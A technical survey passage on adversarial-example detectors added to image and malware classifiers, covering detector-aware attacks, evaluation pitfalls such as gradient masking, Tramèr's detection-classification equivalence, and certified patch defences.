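A detector-aware attack succeeds only if the same altered input is misclassified by the base classifier and scored too low by the detector to raise an alarm. The joint success rate is the share of attacked inputs that meet both conditions. It can't be calculated from the separate rates for the two models, because the inputs that fool the classifier may not be the ones that pass the detector. The system's robust accuracy is one minus the joint success rate. In most of the tests below, Yun and colleagues calculate robust accuracy only on images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack.

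Having to fool a detector as well as the classifier sometimes makes an attack only slightly harder. Under the OR rule, a malware attacker who can test files gets one answer, alarm or no alarm, however many models produced it. To that attacker, the combined system is just another malware classifier, which may have weaknesses similar to the original's. Attackers also have many alterations to choose from. Even a small CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, so many slightly different images may fool the classifier, and the attacker needs only one that the detector also passes.

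A detector makes the attack much harder when changes that help fool the classifier also raise the detector's score. Yun and colleagues measured this conflict for Recovery Testing by comparing the pixel changes that best fool the classifier with those that best evade the detector. A value of −1 means that the two sets of changes point in opposite directions, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The median was −0.76 on images that an attacker unaware of the detector had already altered successfully, but only −0.03 on clean images. The conflict is therefore strong at the end of such an attack but almost absent at the start, and these measurements don't show whether an attacker could avoid it by changing the image in a different way. Logit-layer Testing showed hardly any conflict on either set of images.

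### From ten broken detectors to a standard test

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detection methods from seven papers. They considered an attacker who didn't know about the detector, one who knew everything about it, and one who knew its design but not its trained parameters. Six of the methods did much worse than people had believed even against the unaware attacker. Against the fully informed attacker, five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images.

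One of the ten detectors was strictly an add-on, a separate network that Gong and colleagues trained to distinguish clean images from attacked ones. On handwritten digits, it caught 98% of attacks made without knowledge of the detector, but the attack designed to evade it succeeded every time. That attack needed slightly larger changes to the images, with an average distance of 2.31 instead of 2.05. On CIFAR-10, the increase in distance was under 5%.

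Carlini and Wagner also warned that the most obvious way of combining the attacker's two aims often makes a defence look far more robust than it is. A failed attack may therefore show only that the test was weak. One common cause is gradient masking, which hides a model's gradients, or how small input changes affect its output. Many attacks rely on gradients and fail without them, even though adversarial examples still exist. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes several defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 that turned out to depend on gradient masking. Other researchers got around them shortly after the acceptance decision.

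Testing against an aware attacker wasn't enough. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues defeated thirteen published defences whose designers had already tried to run such tests. A year later, Bryniarski and colleagues introduced Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed to keep the aims of fooling the classifier and evading the detector from interfering with each other, and used it against four detectors. Yun and colleagues list robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for those four (the first four rows below), BEYOND and their own detector. Each column heading gives the largest change allowed to any pixel (as a share of its full range) and the false-positive rate.

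| Detector | 1% change, 5% false positives | 3% change, 5% false positives | 3% change, 50% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trapdoor | 0.0% | 0.0% | 8.0% |
| DLA | 62.6% | 0.0% | 28.2% |
| SID | 6.9% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| SPAM | 1.2% | 0.0% | 38.0% |
| BEYOND | 88.4% | 13.8% | 48.2% |
| Yun and colleagues' combined score | 75.4% | 33.7% | 80.8% |

A detector that flagged half of all images at random would score at least 50% in the last column. Five of the six detectors scored below 50%, so they must have rated many of the successful attack images as more normal than a typical clean image.

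*Fortify the Guardian, Not the Treasure* (Lapid, Dubin and Sipper, 2024) reports one better result for an older design, ContraNet, which kept 89.8% robust accuracy with the 3% change and 5% false positives. ContraNet relies on an image generator that the paper describes as needing a lot of computation and poor at separating similar classes.

Evaluation practice has changed since 2017. Yun et al. and Lapid et al. both attack the classifier and detector together. They report how often an attack fools the classifier and evades the detector at a fixed false-positive rate, a measure they take from Bryniarski et al. Yun et al. also checked for gradient masking with SimBA, an attack that needs no gradients, but they didn't query the detector in that test, so it couldn't reveal masking in the detector.

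### EXE-scanner under direct attack

Kozak and colleagues reran seven of their attack set-ups on 500 malware files, this time against each target classifier combined with EXE-scanner. They kept EXE-scanner's "1%" threshold. The table compares the detection rates with those from the earlier test, which used more files and in which the attacker didn't know about EXE-scanner.

| Attack | Classifier attacked | Classifier alone | With EXE-scanner, unaware attack | With EXE-scanner, aware attack |
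|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAB-Malware | MalConv | 10.45% | 89.93% | 17.92% |
| MAB-Malware | decision trees | 29.44% | 76.47% | 38.72% |
| AMG-PPO | decision trees | 48.36% | 93.97% | 86.92% |
| AMG-Random | decision trees | 66.43% | 93.43% | 87.14% |
| GAMMA | MalConv | 59.23% | 95.69% | 99.06% |
| Gym-Malware, using scores | decision trees | 93.51% | 94.69% | 98.17% |
| Gym-Malware, using verdicts | decision trees | 93.51% | 94.97% | 98.64% |

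How much harder EXE-scanner makes evasion depends on the attack tool. Kozak and colleagues conclude that it makes evasion substantially harder, which is true of AMG-PPO, whose success rate fell from 52% to 13%. An attacker can choose the tool, though, so EXE-scanner's weakest result for each classifier matters most. MAB-Malware still got 82% of its files past MalConv and EXE-scanner together, compared with 90% past MalConv alone. Adding EXE-scanner to the decision trees lowered MAB-Malware's success rate from 71% to 61%.

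In the last three rows, the aware attacks did worse than the unaware ones, which is odd because an attacker who knows about EXE-scanner can always reuse the files that an unaware attack produced. GAMMA's success rate fell from about 4% to under 1%. The smaller sample may explain part of the drop, but the aware search probably also missed files that an attacker could have found.

This may be because Kozak and colleagues kept every tool's earlier settings and changed only the target. AMG-PPO uses an agent that its developers trained before EXE-scanner existed, and AMG-Random picks its edits at random, so neither tool made much use of the add-on's output to choose its edits. An attacker who retrained the agent against the combined system might do better than 13%.

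The test also covers only the lowest threshold. Raising either model's threshold can't stop a file that already passes, so the 82% and 61% success rates are minimums for these files at a budget of either 0.1% or 0.01%.

### Android detectors and a defence that had looked strong

Jafari and Shameli-Sendi built an attack for Android apps described by yes-or-no features, such as whether an app requests a certain permission, and assumed the attacker had full knowledge of both the classifier and the detector. The attack evaded the systems with KDE, DLA, DNN+ and ICNN more than 90% of the time while changing fewer than ten features, and always evaded them when allowed to change 20. The network without a detector was about as easy to evade, so these detectors gave almost no protection against an informed attacker.

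PAD-SMA, which combines a detector with adversarial training, had a much better reputation. In an earlier evaluation, each of 15 attacks succeeded less than 16.55% of the time with no limit on the number of changes. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi's attack succeeded 36.34% of the time with fewer than ten changes, 89.79% with up to 50, and 94.56% with no limit.

Better testing accounts for most of this difference, and their new attack accounts for the rest. In the same experiments, two existing attacks reached about 80% against PAD-SMA. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi criticise earlier studies for running too few attack iterations and using the same settings against every defence. Rounding also affected the results. A version of the Carlini–Wagner attack succeeded either 8.25% or 36.82% of the time against PAD-SMA, depending only on how the researchers rounded its fractional results to yes or no.

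The detector in PAD-SMA seems to contribute little once the attack has no limit. The same attack succeeded 96.62% of the time against AT-MaxMA, an adversarially trained classifier with no detector, only two percentage points more often than against PAD-SMA. PAD-SMA also needs much more computation and misclassifies more benign apps.

These percentages may overstate the danger from real apps, because Jafari and Shameli-Sendi changed lists of features without building the apps. They assume an attacker can turn an altered list back into a working program, which may not always be possible. Kozak and colleagues altered actual program files, so their results don't depend on that assumption.

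### An image detector with an ordinary and a robust classifier

With an ordinary classifier, the detector of Yun and colleagues lost most of its effectiveness once the attack took it into account. At 5% false positives, robust accuracy fell from 99.27% under PGD that ignored the detector to between 20.72% and 23.39% when the attack also tried to lower the detector's score. The range covers three settings of the weight the attack gave to the detector relative to the classifier.

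Even 20.72% probably overstates robust accuracy. It came from the largest detector weight tested, and accuracy fell with each increase in that weight, so a larger one might have lowered it further. Yun and colleagues also averaged the results over five runs, whereas a real attacker could try every setting and several random starts on the same image, then use whichever version worked.

The result was very different with an adversarially trained base classifier. Robust accuracy under the same kind of attack was between 93.32% and 93.57%. Yun and colleagues don't report how that classifier did by itself in this test, so readers can't work out how much the detector added.

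Other results give a rough idea of how much the detector contributes. At 25% false positives, BEYOND's robust accuracy was 19.45% with the ordinary classifier and 93.20% with the robust one, while Yun and colleagues' detector went from 44–54% to 94–95%. The gap between the detectors shrank from at least 25 points to about two or less, which suggests that much of the robustness came from the classifier. The detectors probably contributed too. A third defence reached only 75.09% with the robust classifier, and a system can't have lower robust accuracy than the classifier inside it. If the classifier was the same and the attacks were equally strong, the classifier alone could reach at most about 75%, and the detectors must have provided the rest.

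In the separate experiment described earlier, the detector added 27 points to the robust accuracy of the most robust classifier, or about a third of the system's total. That may be the best available estimate, although the two experiments aren't directly comparable, partly because the 93% excludes images that the classifier got wrong before the attack.

Accepting more false alarms barely helps the robust system. At the setting with the most weight on the detector, raising the false-positive rate from 5% to 20% increased robust accuracy only from 93.32% to 93.43%. The few attacks that succeeded had very low detector scores, so a somewhat lower threshold couldn't catch them.

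The test of the robust system was respectable but narrow. Each attack run had 50 steps and could follow gradients through parts of the detector that would normally block them. But Yun and colleagues report only one kind of detector-aware attack against this system, and they list stronger attacks, better use of restarts and query-based attacks as future work. A better attack could therefore lower the 93% considerably, as happened with PAD-SMA.

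In their experiments with the ordinary classifier, whether combining the scores helped depended on the attack. Under Orthogonal-PGD at a 50% false-positive rate, combining Recovery Testing and Logit-layer Testing gave a robust accuracy of 80.77%, compared with about 56% for either score alone. Under the other attack at the same rate, the combination gave 68.53%, compared with 75.56% for Recovery Testing alone. A designer who tried only one of these attacks could reach the wrong conclusion about whether to combine the scores.

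### Retraining the detector on aware attacks

The most direct response to these failures is to train the detector on the attacks that defeat it. Lapid and colleagues do this with a method called RADAR. They keep the classifier fixed and train the detector on an equal mix of clean and attack images. They generate the attack images throughout training, targeting both the classifier and the current detector, so the attacks change as the detector improves.

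Lapid and colleagues tested six detector designs on CIFAR-10, photographs of house numbers, and 50 ImageNet classes. They first trained the detectors on attacks designed to fool only the classifier. The detectors caught nearly all of these, but attacks designed to evade the detector too succeeded 84% to 99% of the time on average at a 5% false-positive rate. After the detectors were retrained with RADAR, the average success rate on each dataset was at most 2%, and the highest single result was 6%. The success rate reached 17% when the researchers varied how much an attack could change an image.

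If these results held against all attacks, they would nearly solve the problem. They would also be surprising, because *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* proves that robust detection implies robust classification.

RADAR's robust accuracy rose from 99.2% to 99.8% when the limit on the attack's change to each pixel was raised from 1% to 3%, which is a reason to doubt these results. An attacker allowed the larger change can still submit the smaller one, so a thorough search should never do worse under the higher limit. The attack probably used the full limit and missed less conspicuous changes that would have worked.

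Lapid and colleagues also observed that the attacker's progress stalled after a few steps against the retrained detectors, and took this as a sign of resilience. Gradient masking would produce much the same stall. Wiyatno and colleagues note that an early form of adversarial training for classifiers had also seemed to resist fully informed attackers until other researchers traced its success to gradient masking. A gradient-free attack that queried both the classifier and the detector could help distinguish resilience from masking, but Lapid and colleagues tested only the aware attack used in training, a similar attack from the same paper, and ordinary PGD.

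The RADAR paper also says that its method has no trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, because the classifier doesn't change. But this applies only to the classifier's own answers, and at a 5% false-positive rate the system still rejects one clean image in 20. Training also takes more computation, which is why the experiments used only 50 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

RADAR stops attacks that used to succeed almost every time, so it makes the attacker's job harder even if a better attack would defeat it. An operator of EXE-scanner could similarly try training it on the MAB-Malware files that got past it, though Kozak and colleagues did not test this. Files that pass both models may closely resemble benign programs, so training on them could raise the scores of benign programs too. The threshold would then have to rise to stay within a false-positive budget of 0.1%.

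### Limited knowledge, query costs and secrecy

Incomplete knowledge does not seem to hinder attackers much, though detector builders can also object that real attackers know less than these tests assume. Carlini and Wagner's partly informed attacker trained a substitute detector on separate data, made images that fooled it, and used them against the real one. They report that this attack also broke the detectors that had withstood attackers unaware of them.

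The tools in the direct attacks on EXE-scanner didn't use gradients either, only the system's outputs, and MAB-Malware still succeeded 82% of the time against MalConv with EXE-scanner. Hiding the scores and returning only a verdict may not help much. Gym-Malware had almost the same success rate with and without scores, although both rates were too low for this to be a good test.

The number of queries an attack needs matters more when the operator controls access. Kozak and colleagues allowed GAMMA 100 queries, and Yun and colleagues allowed SimBA 1,000 per image. An attacker who buys an antivirus product and runs it on a disconnected computer can easily make that many queries without the vendor learning of them. A cloud service can limit queries, charge for them or look for a series of similar files. Kozak and colleagues describe work by Quiring and colleagues that included a defence for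 recognising an attack in progress by comparing incoming samples. Kozak and colleagues don't report how MAB-Malware's success changes with the number of queries, so the value of a limit is unknown.

The EXE-scanner results show the value of secrecy more clearly. With MalConv as the base classifier, about 72 percentage points of the detection rate against MAB-Malware depended on the attacker not being able to test files against the add-on. A company that builds a private detector for its own mail server might keep that advantage for some time, but a vendor whose customers can all test files on the product can't expect to. The operator may also not learn that secrecy has been lost until attacks have started to succeed.

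### A checklist for a credible evaluation

These checks apply both to a published result and to an operator's own test.

- Does the study report joint success? It should count an input as an evasion only if the same input fools the classifier and passes the detector, and say whether it excludes inputs that the classifier got wrong before the attack.
- Did the attack target the whole system? The attacker should be able to use the answers of both models, joined by the rule and thresholds that the operator will deploy. For malware, the altered files should still run and do their harm.
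- Did the researchers fix a low false-positive budget in advance, using benign inputs that are not in the test? The direct attacks on EXE-scanner used a 1% threshold and the image tests at least 5%. For a malware product with a budget of 0.1%, those detection rates are upper limits on the same attacked inputs.
- Did they run more than one kind of attack, and tune each to the defence? At least one should work without gradients and query the detector as well as the classifier. An input should count as lost if any attack or any run succeeds on it. If three attacks each succeed on a different 20% of inputs, the attacker's success rate is 60%.
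- Does the attack get stronger when it should? Its success rate should not fall when the attacker gets more knowledge, more steps or a larger allowance for changes. If it does, the researchers need a better attack before they can draw conclusions about the detector.
- Do the results include the base classifier alone under an equally strong attack? Without that figure, a reader can't tell how much protection the add-on provides.

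## What an add-on detector can and cannot guarantee

Test results cover only the attacks that testers tried, while a guarantee covers every input that meets its conditions, including attacks nobody has invented yet. An add-on detector can come with guarantees that the system keeps the base classifier's detections and that false alarms on ordinary inputs stay within a limit, but a guarantee that it will catch attacks is much harder to get.

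### Keeping the base classifier's detections

Under the OR rule, a file passes the system only if both the base classifier and the add-on pass it, so any file that passes the system would also pass the base classifier alone. Even an attacker with the weights of both models therefore can't build a file that the base classifier flags and the system passes. Likewise, if an image classifier's add-on can only refuse inputs, the system never returns a wrong label that the classifier wouldn't have returned by itself.

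The argument holds even for an add-on that never raises an alarm, because the subset can be as large as the original set. It also sets no limit on how quickly an attacker can find a file that passes. If the operator lets users see the add-on's score, that feedback might speed up the search.

The guarantee also requires the base classifier to give the same verdicts as it did before the add-on. If the operator raises the base threshold to make room for the add-on's false alarms, the system can miss malware that was previously detected. Lowering the base threshold loses no detections, but it adds false alarms and leaves less of the false-alarm budget for the add-on. The guarantee covers only whether an alarm is raised, so it doesn't help if analysts have learned to ignore alarms.

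The guarantee fails if the add-on can overturn a malicious verdict. *Adversarial Campaign Mitigation via ROC-Centric Prognostics* (Echauz, Kenemer and colleagues, 2019) gives an example. Input scores are spread evenly between −10 and 10, and the base classifier calls an input malicious if its score is above zero. This is the best possible use of the score, and it is right 93% of the time. A detector then flags inputs that score within about 2.6 of zero, where most of the errors are, and the system reverses the verdict on each of them. Accuracy falls to 79% because the base classifier was right on about 76% of the flagged inputs, and the reversed verdicts are right on only 24%.

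Under the OR rule, the same detector could reverse only benign verdicts, so no detections would be lost. The detection rate would rise from 93% to 99%, and the false-positive rate from 7% to 27%. The operator could get exactly the same result by lowering the base threshold to −2.6, because this detector uses only the base classifier's score.

### A limit on false alarms from ordinary inputs

The rank rule limits the average false-positive rate if new benign inputs come from the same population as the calibration set and the operator fixed the scoring method in advance. To meet the second condition, Yun and colleagues use separate sets of benign images to train their detector, convert its scores into ranks, and set its threshold.

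A calibrated threshold limits the false positive rate even if the detector is bad at catching attacks. For example, if an add-on gives every file a random score and its threshold is calibrated to a 0.1% false positive rate, it flags 0.1% of benign files and only 0.1% of attacks.

Software changes can break the first condition by accident, and an attacker can break it on purpose by submitting harmless inputs designed to raise alarms. In the model from Echauz and colleagues, an attacker can raise the false-positive rate by adding difficult benign inputs to the stream and can independently lower the detection rate by adding difficult malicious ones.

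Such files may be easy to make for EXE-scanner. It recognises altered malware partly by the number of sections, the number of printable strings and the file size, all of which anyone can increase in a harmless program. Increasing them might not be enough to trigger an alarm, because the score also depends on traces of the original malware. Kozak and colleagues tested only attempts to avoid alarms, so nobody knows how hard it is to trigger them.

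A small number of these files can sharply reduce the share of correct alarms in a system with a strict false-positive budget. In the earlier stream of 81,000 files, a system with a 0.1% false-positive rate raises 900 correct alarms and 80 false ones. If an attacker adds 800 harmless files that all raise alarms, the share of correct alarms drops from 92% to 51%. The attacker could use the confusion to hide a real attack, or hope that the operator raises the threshold or turns the add-on off. Similarly, a sticker that makes a classifier refuse to read a road sign could stop self-driving cars without causing a wrong reading.

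Operators can limit how many files each source submits, and they can review similar alarms as a group. If alarms rise suddenly, operators should find out who is causing the rise before raising the threshold.

### How a robust detector becomes a robust classifier

In *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, Florian Tramèr proved that a detector that reliably catches attacks can be turned into a classifier that reliably resists them. The proof concerns a system that either labels an input or rejects it. The system is robust on a clean image *x* at distance ε if it labels *x* correctly and either correctly labels or rejects every other image within ε of *x*.

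The distance can be any measure that obeys the triangle inequality, which means that going from one image to another directly is never longer than going through a third. From such a system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects anything:

1. Run the system on the input. If the system accepts it, return the system's label.
2. If the system rejects it, search all the images within ε/2 of the input for one that the system accepts, and return the label of that image.
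3. If there is no such image, return a random label.

This classifier is robust at distance ε/2. Suppose an attacker changes *x* by at most ε/2 to produce *z*. If the system accepts *z*, its label must be correct, because *z* is within ε of *x*. If the system rejects *z*, the search must find an accepted image, because the system accepts *x* and *x* is within ε/2 of *z*. The search may find a different accepted image, *w*, first. But *w* is within ε/2 of *z* and therefore within ε of *x*, so its label must also be correct.

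Error-correcting codes work the same way. A code that can detect a certain number of errors in a message can correct half that number by choosing the nearest valid message.

The construction also works in reverse. Given a classifier that is robust at ε/2, a detector can reject any input that has a differently labelled image within ε/2 of it. A harmfully altered image gets past this detector only if the classifier gives the same wrong label to everything within ε/2 of it. But if the altered image is within ε of the original, some point lies within ε/2 of both, and the classifier labels that point correctly. The detector therefore catches every harmful change up to ε, but it also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust. With unlimited computing time, the option to reject inputs thus at most doubles the distance over which a system can be robust.

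These constructions cannot be used directly because they would take too long to compute. Even if the search tried only two values for each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 image, the number of candidates would have 925 digits. Optimisation methods are much faster, but with a neural network they can fail to find an accepted image when one exists.

The result still matters because the new classifier needs no training data beyond the detector's. Tramèr cites evidence that robust classifiers are limited more by data than by computing power. A claim of 90% robust accuracy for a detector should therefore be about as surprising as the same claim for a classifier at half the distance.

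For malware under the OR rule, even the factor of two disappears. The system can only raise an alarm or pass a file, so flagging a file as manipulated is the same as calling it malicious. A system that raised an alarm on every altered version of a malicious file within ε would already be a robust malware classifier at the full distance ε, without any search.

### Checking the claims of published detectors

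Tramèr applied this result to 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he started from 100% and subtracted the false-positive rate, the share of missed attacks and the classifier's error on clean images to get a minimum for the robust accuracy it claimed. He then compared each claim with the best robust classifier of the time at half the distance. Twelve of the 14 detectors implied a classifier more robust than any that existed. The table shows three detectors described earlier and two more, from Miller and colleagues (2019) and Raghuram and colleagues (2021).

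| Detector | Images | Robust accuracy claimed, at least | Best classifier at half the distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feinman and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 43% | 36% |
| Feature squeezing | ImageNet | 67% | 54% |
| Lee and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 81% | 59% |
| Miller and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 75% | 30% |
| Raghuram and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 56% | 10% |

None of the papers claimed a breakthrough in robust classification. Most tested their defences against a few fixed attacks that were designed without considering the detector, and stronger attacks later broke many of these defences.

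Raghuram and colleagues tested detector-aware attacks, but those attacks must have been weak. On handwritten digits, their detector missed at most 5% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 20%, even though the attacker was allowed to change an image by more than the average distance to the nearest image of a different digit. With that much freedom, an attacker could usually replace the image with a real image of another digit, which no detector could distinguish from a clean input.

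The comparison shows which results need a harder test, but it can't prove that a detector fails, since its designers may have found something new. For example, the RADAR detectors described earlier had a robust accuracy of 99.8% at a 5% false-positive rate when an attack could change each pixel by 3%. With a base classifier that mislabels 8% of clean images, this would imply a classifier with about 87% robust accuracy at half that change. The best classifier in Tramèr's comparison reached 79%.

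### Would a working detector have improved training?

Echauz and colleagues raise the more basic objection that if someone could accurately detect the inputs that cause errors, developers would already have used that detector to improve the classifier's training. In their own example this is true by design, because the base classifier is already as good as possible and the detector has no further evidence.

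A real base classifier may never have seen the altered files that the add-on learned from, and retraining it on those files might work as well as using the add-on. Kozak and colleagues compared retrained classifiers with EXE-scanner after training both on the same altered files. Full retraining caught more adversarial files than the system with EXE-scanner at the 1% and 0.1% budgets, which supports the case for retraining. It caught far fewer at 0.01%, but that setting is the least reliable.

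An operator who can retrain the model should therefore take the objection seriously, although it doesn't account for the fact that retraining changes some of the model's verdicts on malware. Tramèr's construction also suggests that it could be hard to transfer what a detector has learned to a classifier, because turning the detector into a classifier requires an impractical search for each rejected input.

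### Provable detection of image patches

An add-on can provably detect one narrow kind of attack, the adversarial patch. In this attack, the attacker can change the pixels in a small region of an image however they like, for example by putting a sticker on a road sign, but can't change the rest.

Tramèr notes that his proof doesn't cover patches, because patch size doesn't obey the triangle inequality. If one patch changes the top left corner of an image and another then changes the bottom right, each step is a single patch, but the result differs from the original in two places. A guarantee against one patch doesn't cover that image, so the search could return a wrong label.

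*Minority Reports Defense* (2020) proposed detecting patches by covering parts of the image. The operator chooses masks so that, wherever a patch of the permitted size is, at least one mask hides it completely. The classifier labels the full image and each masked view, and the system raises an alarm if any view gets a different label from the full image. *CrossCert* (2024) describes this consistency check as the standard one for such detectors.

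Suppose every masked view of a clean image gets the correct label, "stop sign". An attacker then adds a patch, and one of the masks hides all of it. Under that mask, the attacked image is identical to the clean one, so the classifier still labels that view "stop sign". If the patch changes the label of the full image, the two labels disagree and the system raises an alarm; otherwise, the attack has failed. This guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the classifier and the masks.

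The proof fails when a mask alone can cause a misclassification. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 50 km/h sign that the classifier reads as 100 km/h under some of the masks. An attacker can put a patch where one of those masks would hide it, and design the patch so that the classifier also reads 100 km/h in the full image and all the other masked views. The detector then raises no alarm because the predictions all agree.

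### Certified images and false alarms

An image is certified if the proof applies to it. Zhou and colleagues certified 69.3% of ImageNet test images for patches covering 2% of the image. The classifier they used labelled 82.5% of the test images correctly, and the system flagged 16.0% of the correctly labelled clean images.

Two variations of the alarm rule use the classifier's confidence in its labels. *PatchGuard++* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) raises an alarm only if a view gets a different label from the full image, with confidence above a threshold. This reduces false alarms, but an image is certified only if every view gets the correct label with confidence above that threshold. Zhou and colleagues' HiCert also raises an alarm if a view gets the same label as the full image but with low confidence.

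HiCert can certify an image even if the classifier mislabels some masked views of it. Suppose the classifier gives the view that hides the patch the wrong label, 100, with a confidence of 0.6, and the threshold is 0.8. The attacker can't change that view. If the classifier also labels the full image 100, HiCert raises an alarm because the view's confidence is below the threshold. If it gives the full image any other wrong label, HiCert raises an alarm because the two labels differ.

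Zhou and colleagues tested all three rules with the same classifier and masks. The table includes only certified images that the classifier also labels correctly.

| Alarm rule | Images certified | Correctly labelled clean images flagged | Certified and not flagged when clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement with confidence above 0.9 | 13.7% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Disagreement with confidence above 0.8 | 42.4% | 0.7% | 42.4% |
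| Disagreement with confidence above 0.5 | 61.4% | 5.6% | 61.4% |
| Any disagreement | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
| Any disagreement, or agreement with confidence below 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| Any disagreement, or agreement with confidence below 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| Any disagreement, or agreement with confidence below 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

HiCert certifies 82.0% of images, nearly all of those that the classifier labels correctly, but it flags almost half of the correctly labelled images when nobody is attacking. Only 42.4% of all images are both certified and usable without a fallback. That is less than with the plain rule, so HiCert makes sense only where a missed attack is far worse than a needless refusal. The rule from Xiang and Mittal is better for an operator who can tolerate few false positives, because it certifies 42.4% of images while flagging only 0.7%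 of the correctly labelled ones.

Much of the progress since 2021 comes from better base classifiers. Xiang and Mittal originally masked a network's internal features, which required a network that processes small parts of the image separately. That version certified 39.0% of ImageNet images at a confidence threshold of 0.5. With a modern classifier and masks on the image itself, the same rule certifies 61.4%.

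Images without a certificate get little protection. Zhou and colleagues attacked the plain rule with real patches covering 2% of the image, and the attack succeeded on almost every ImageNet image that the rule couldn't certify.

The operator also has to guess the largest patch an attacker will use. *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches* (2023) points out that a mask smaller than the patch cannot cover it. Larger masks hide more of the object, so fewer images can be certified. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the plain rule certified 81.7% of images against patches 16 pixels wide but about 41% against patches 112 pixels wide, which cover about a quarter of the picture. HiCert fell from 87.4% to about 55%. An attacker with two patches can defeat masks designed for one. Applying two masks at a time restores the guarantee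 but causes somewhat more false alarms.

With 36 masks, HiCert took 0.16 seconds per image, which is too slow for a self-driving car's vision system. Fewer, larger masks cut this to as little as 0.02 seconds with little loss of performance.

Windows malware has no obvious equivalent of a patch. For many of the attacks on EXE-scanner, a mask large enough to hide all the changes could also hide most of the program.

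### Certificates for the label itself

Masks can also recover the correct label instead of raising an alarm. *PatchCleanser* (2021) does this for any image classifier. If the masked views disagree, it takes each view whose label differs from the majority and applies every mask again to that view. If the view's label stays the same under all the second masks, the system returns that label. The certificate requires the classifier to give the correct label under every pair of masks, a stricter condition than for detection. With 36 masks, certification requires checking 666 views of each image instead of 36.

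More images meet that condition if the classifier is trained on masked images. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) trains a classifier this way and keeps PatchCleanser's guarantee. But this training changes the base classifier's weights, which an add-on is supposed to leave unchanged.

These certificates apply to clean images that the operator tests in advance. The operator doesn't know whether a new photograph already has a patch on it. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) proves that earlier masking methods can never certify an image whose label a patch has changed. Its method combines up to four masks and can certify the label it recovers from such an image. It did so for 35.1% of ImageNet images with patches 16 pixels wide, which cover about 0.5% of the picture.

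For small changes spread over the whole image, certified systems with a reject option usually train the classifier and the rejection together. Tramèr compares one such system, by Sheikholeslami and colleagues (2021), with a certified classifier that never rejects. On CIFAR-10, the system with rejection had a certified robust accuracy of 37% when an attack could change each pixel by about 3%. The classifier without rejection reached 39% when the attack could change each pixel by half as much. This is almost exactly the factor-of-two difference in allowed change that his proof permits. Both accuracies are far below the 90% or more that ordinary classifiers get on clean images.

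Randomised smoothing, which takes a majority vote over noisy copies of the input, gives a certificate without any detector. A small attack can change only some of the votes, so it can't overturn a label that has a large enough lead. Kozak and colleagues describe RS-Del (Huang and colleagues, 2023), a version for malware that makes each of 1,000 copies by deleting more than 90% of a program's bytes at random. An ordinary malware classifier would perform poorly on such fragments, so the operator has to train one on them.

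A simplified example shows how many changed bytes this kind of certificate can cover. Suppose each copy keeps each byte with a probability of 1%, and the classifier calls 99% of the copies malicious. If an attacker changes *r* bytes, a share 0.99ʳ of the copies contains none of them and keeps the same label. The malicious share of the vote can therefore fall by at most 1 − 0.99ʳ, and it stays above half as long as *r* is 66 or less. That would cover PartialDOS, which changes 58 bytes, but not FullDOS, which changes 117, or GAMMA, which adds more than 300,000.
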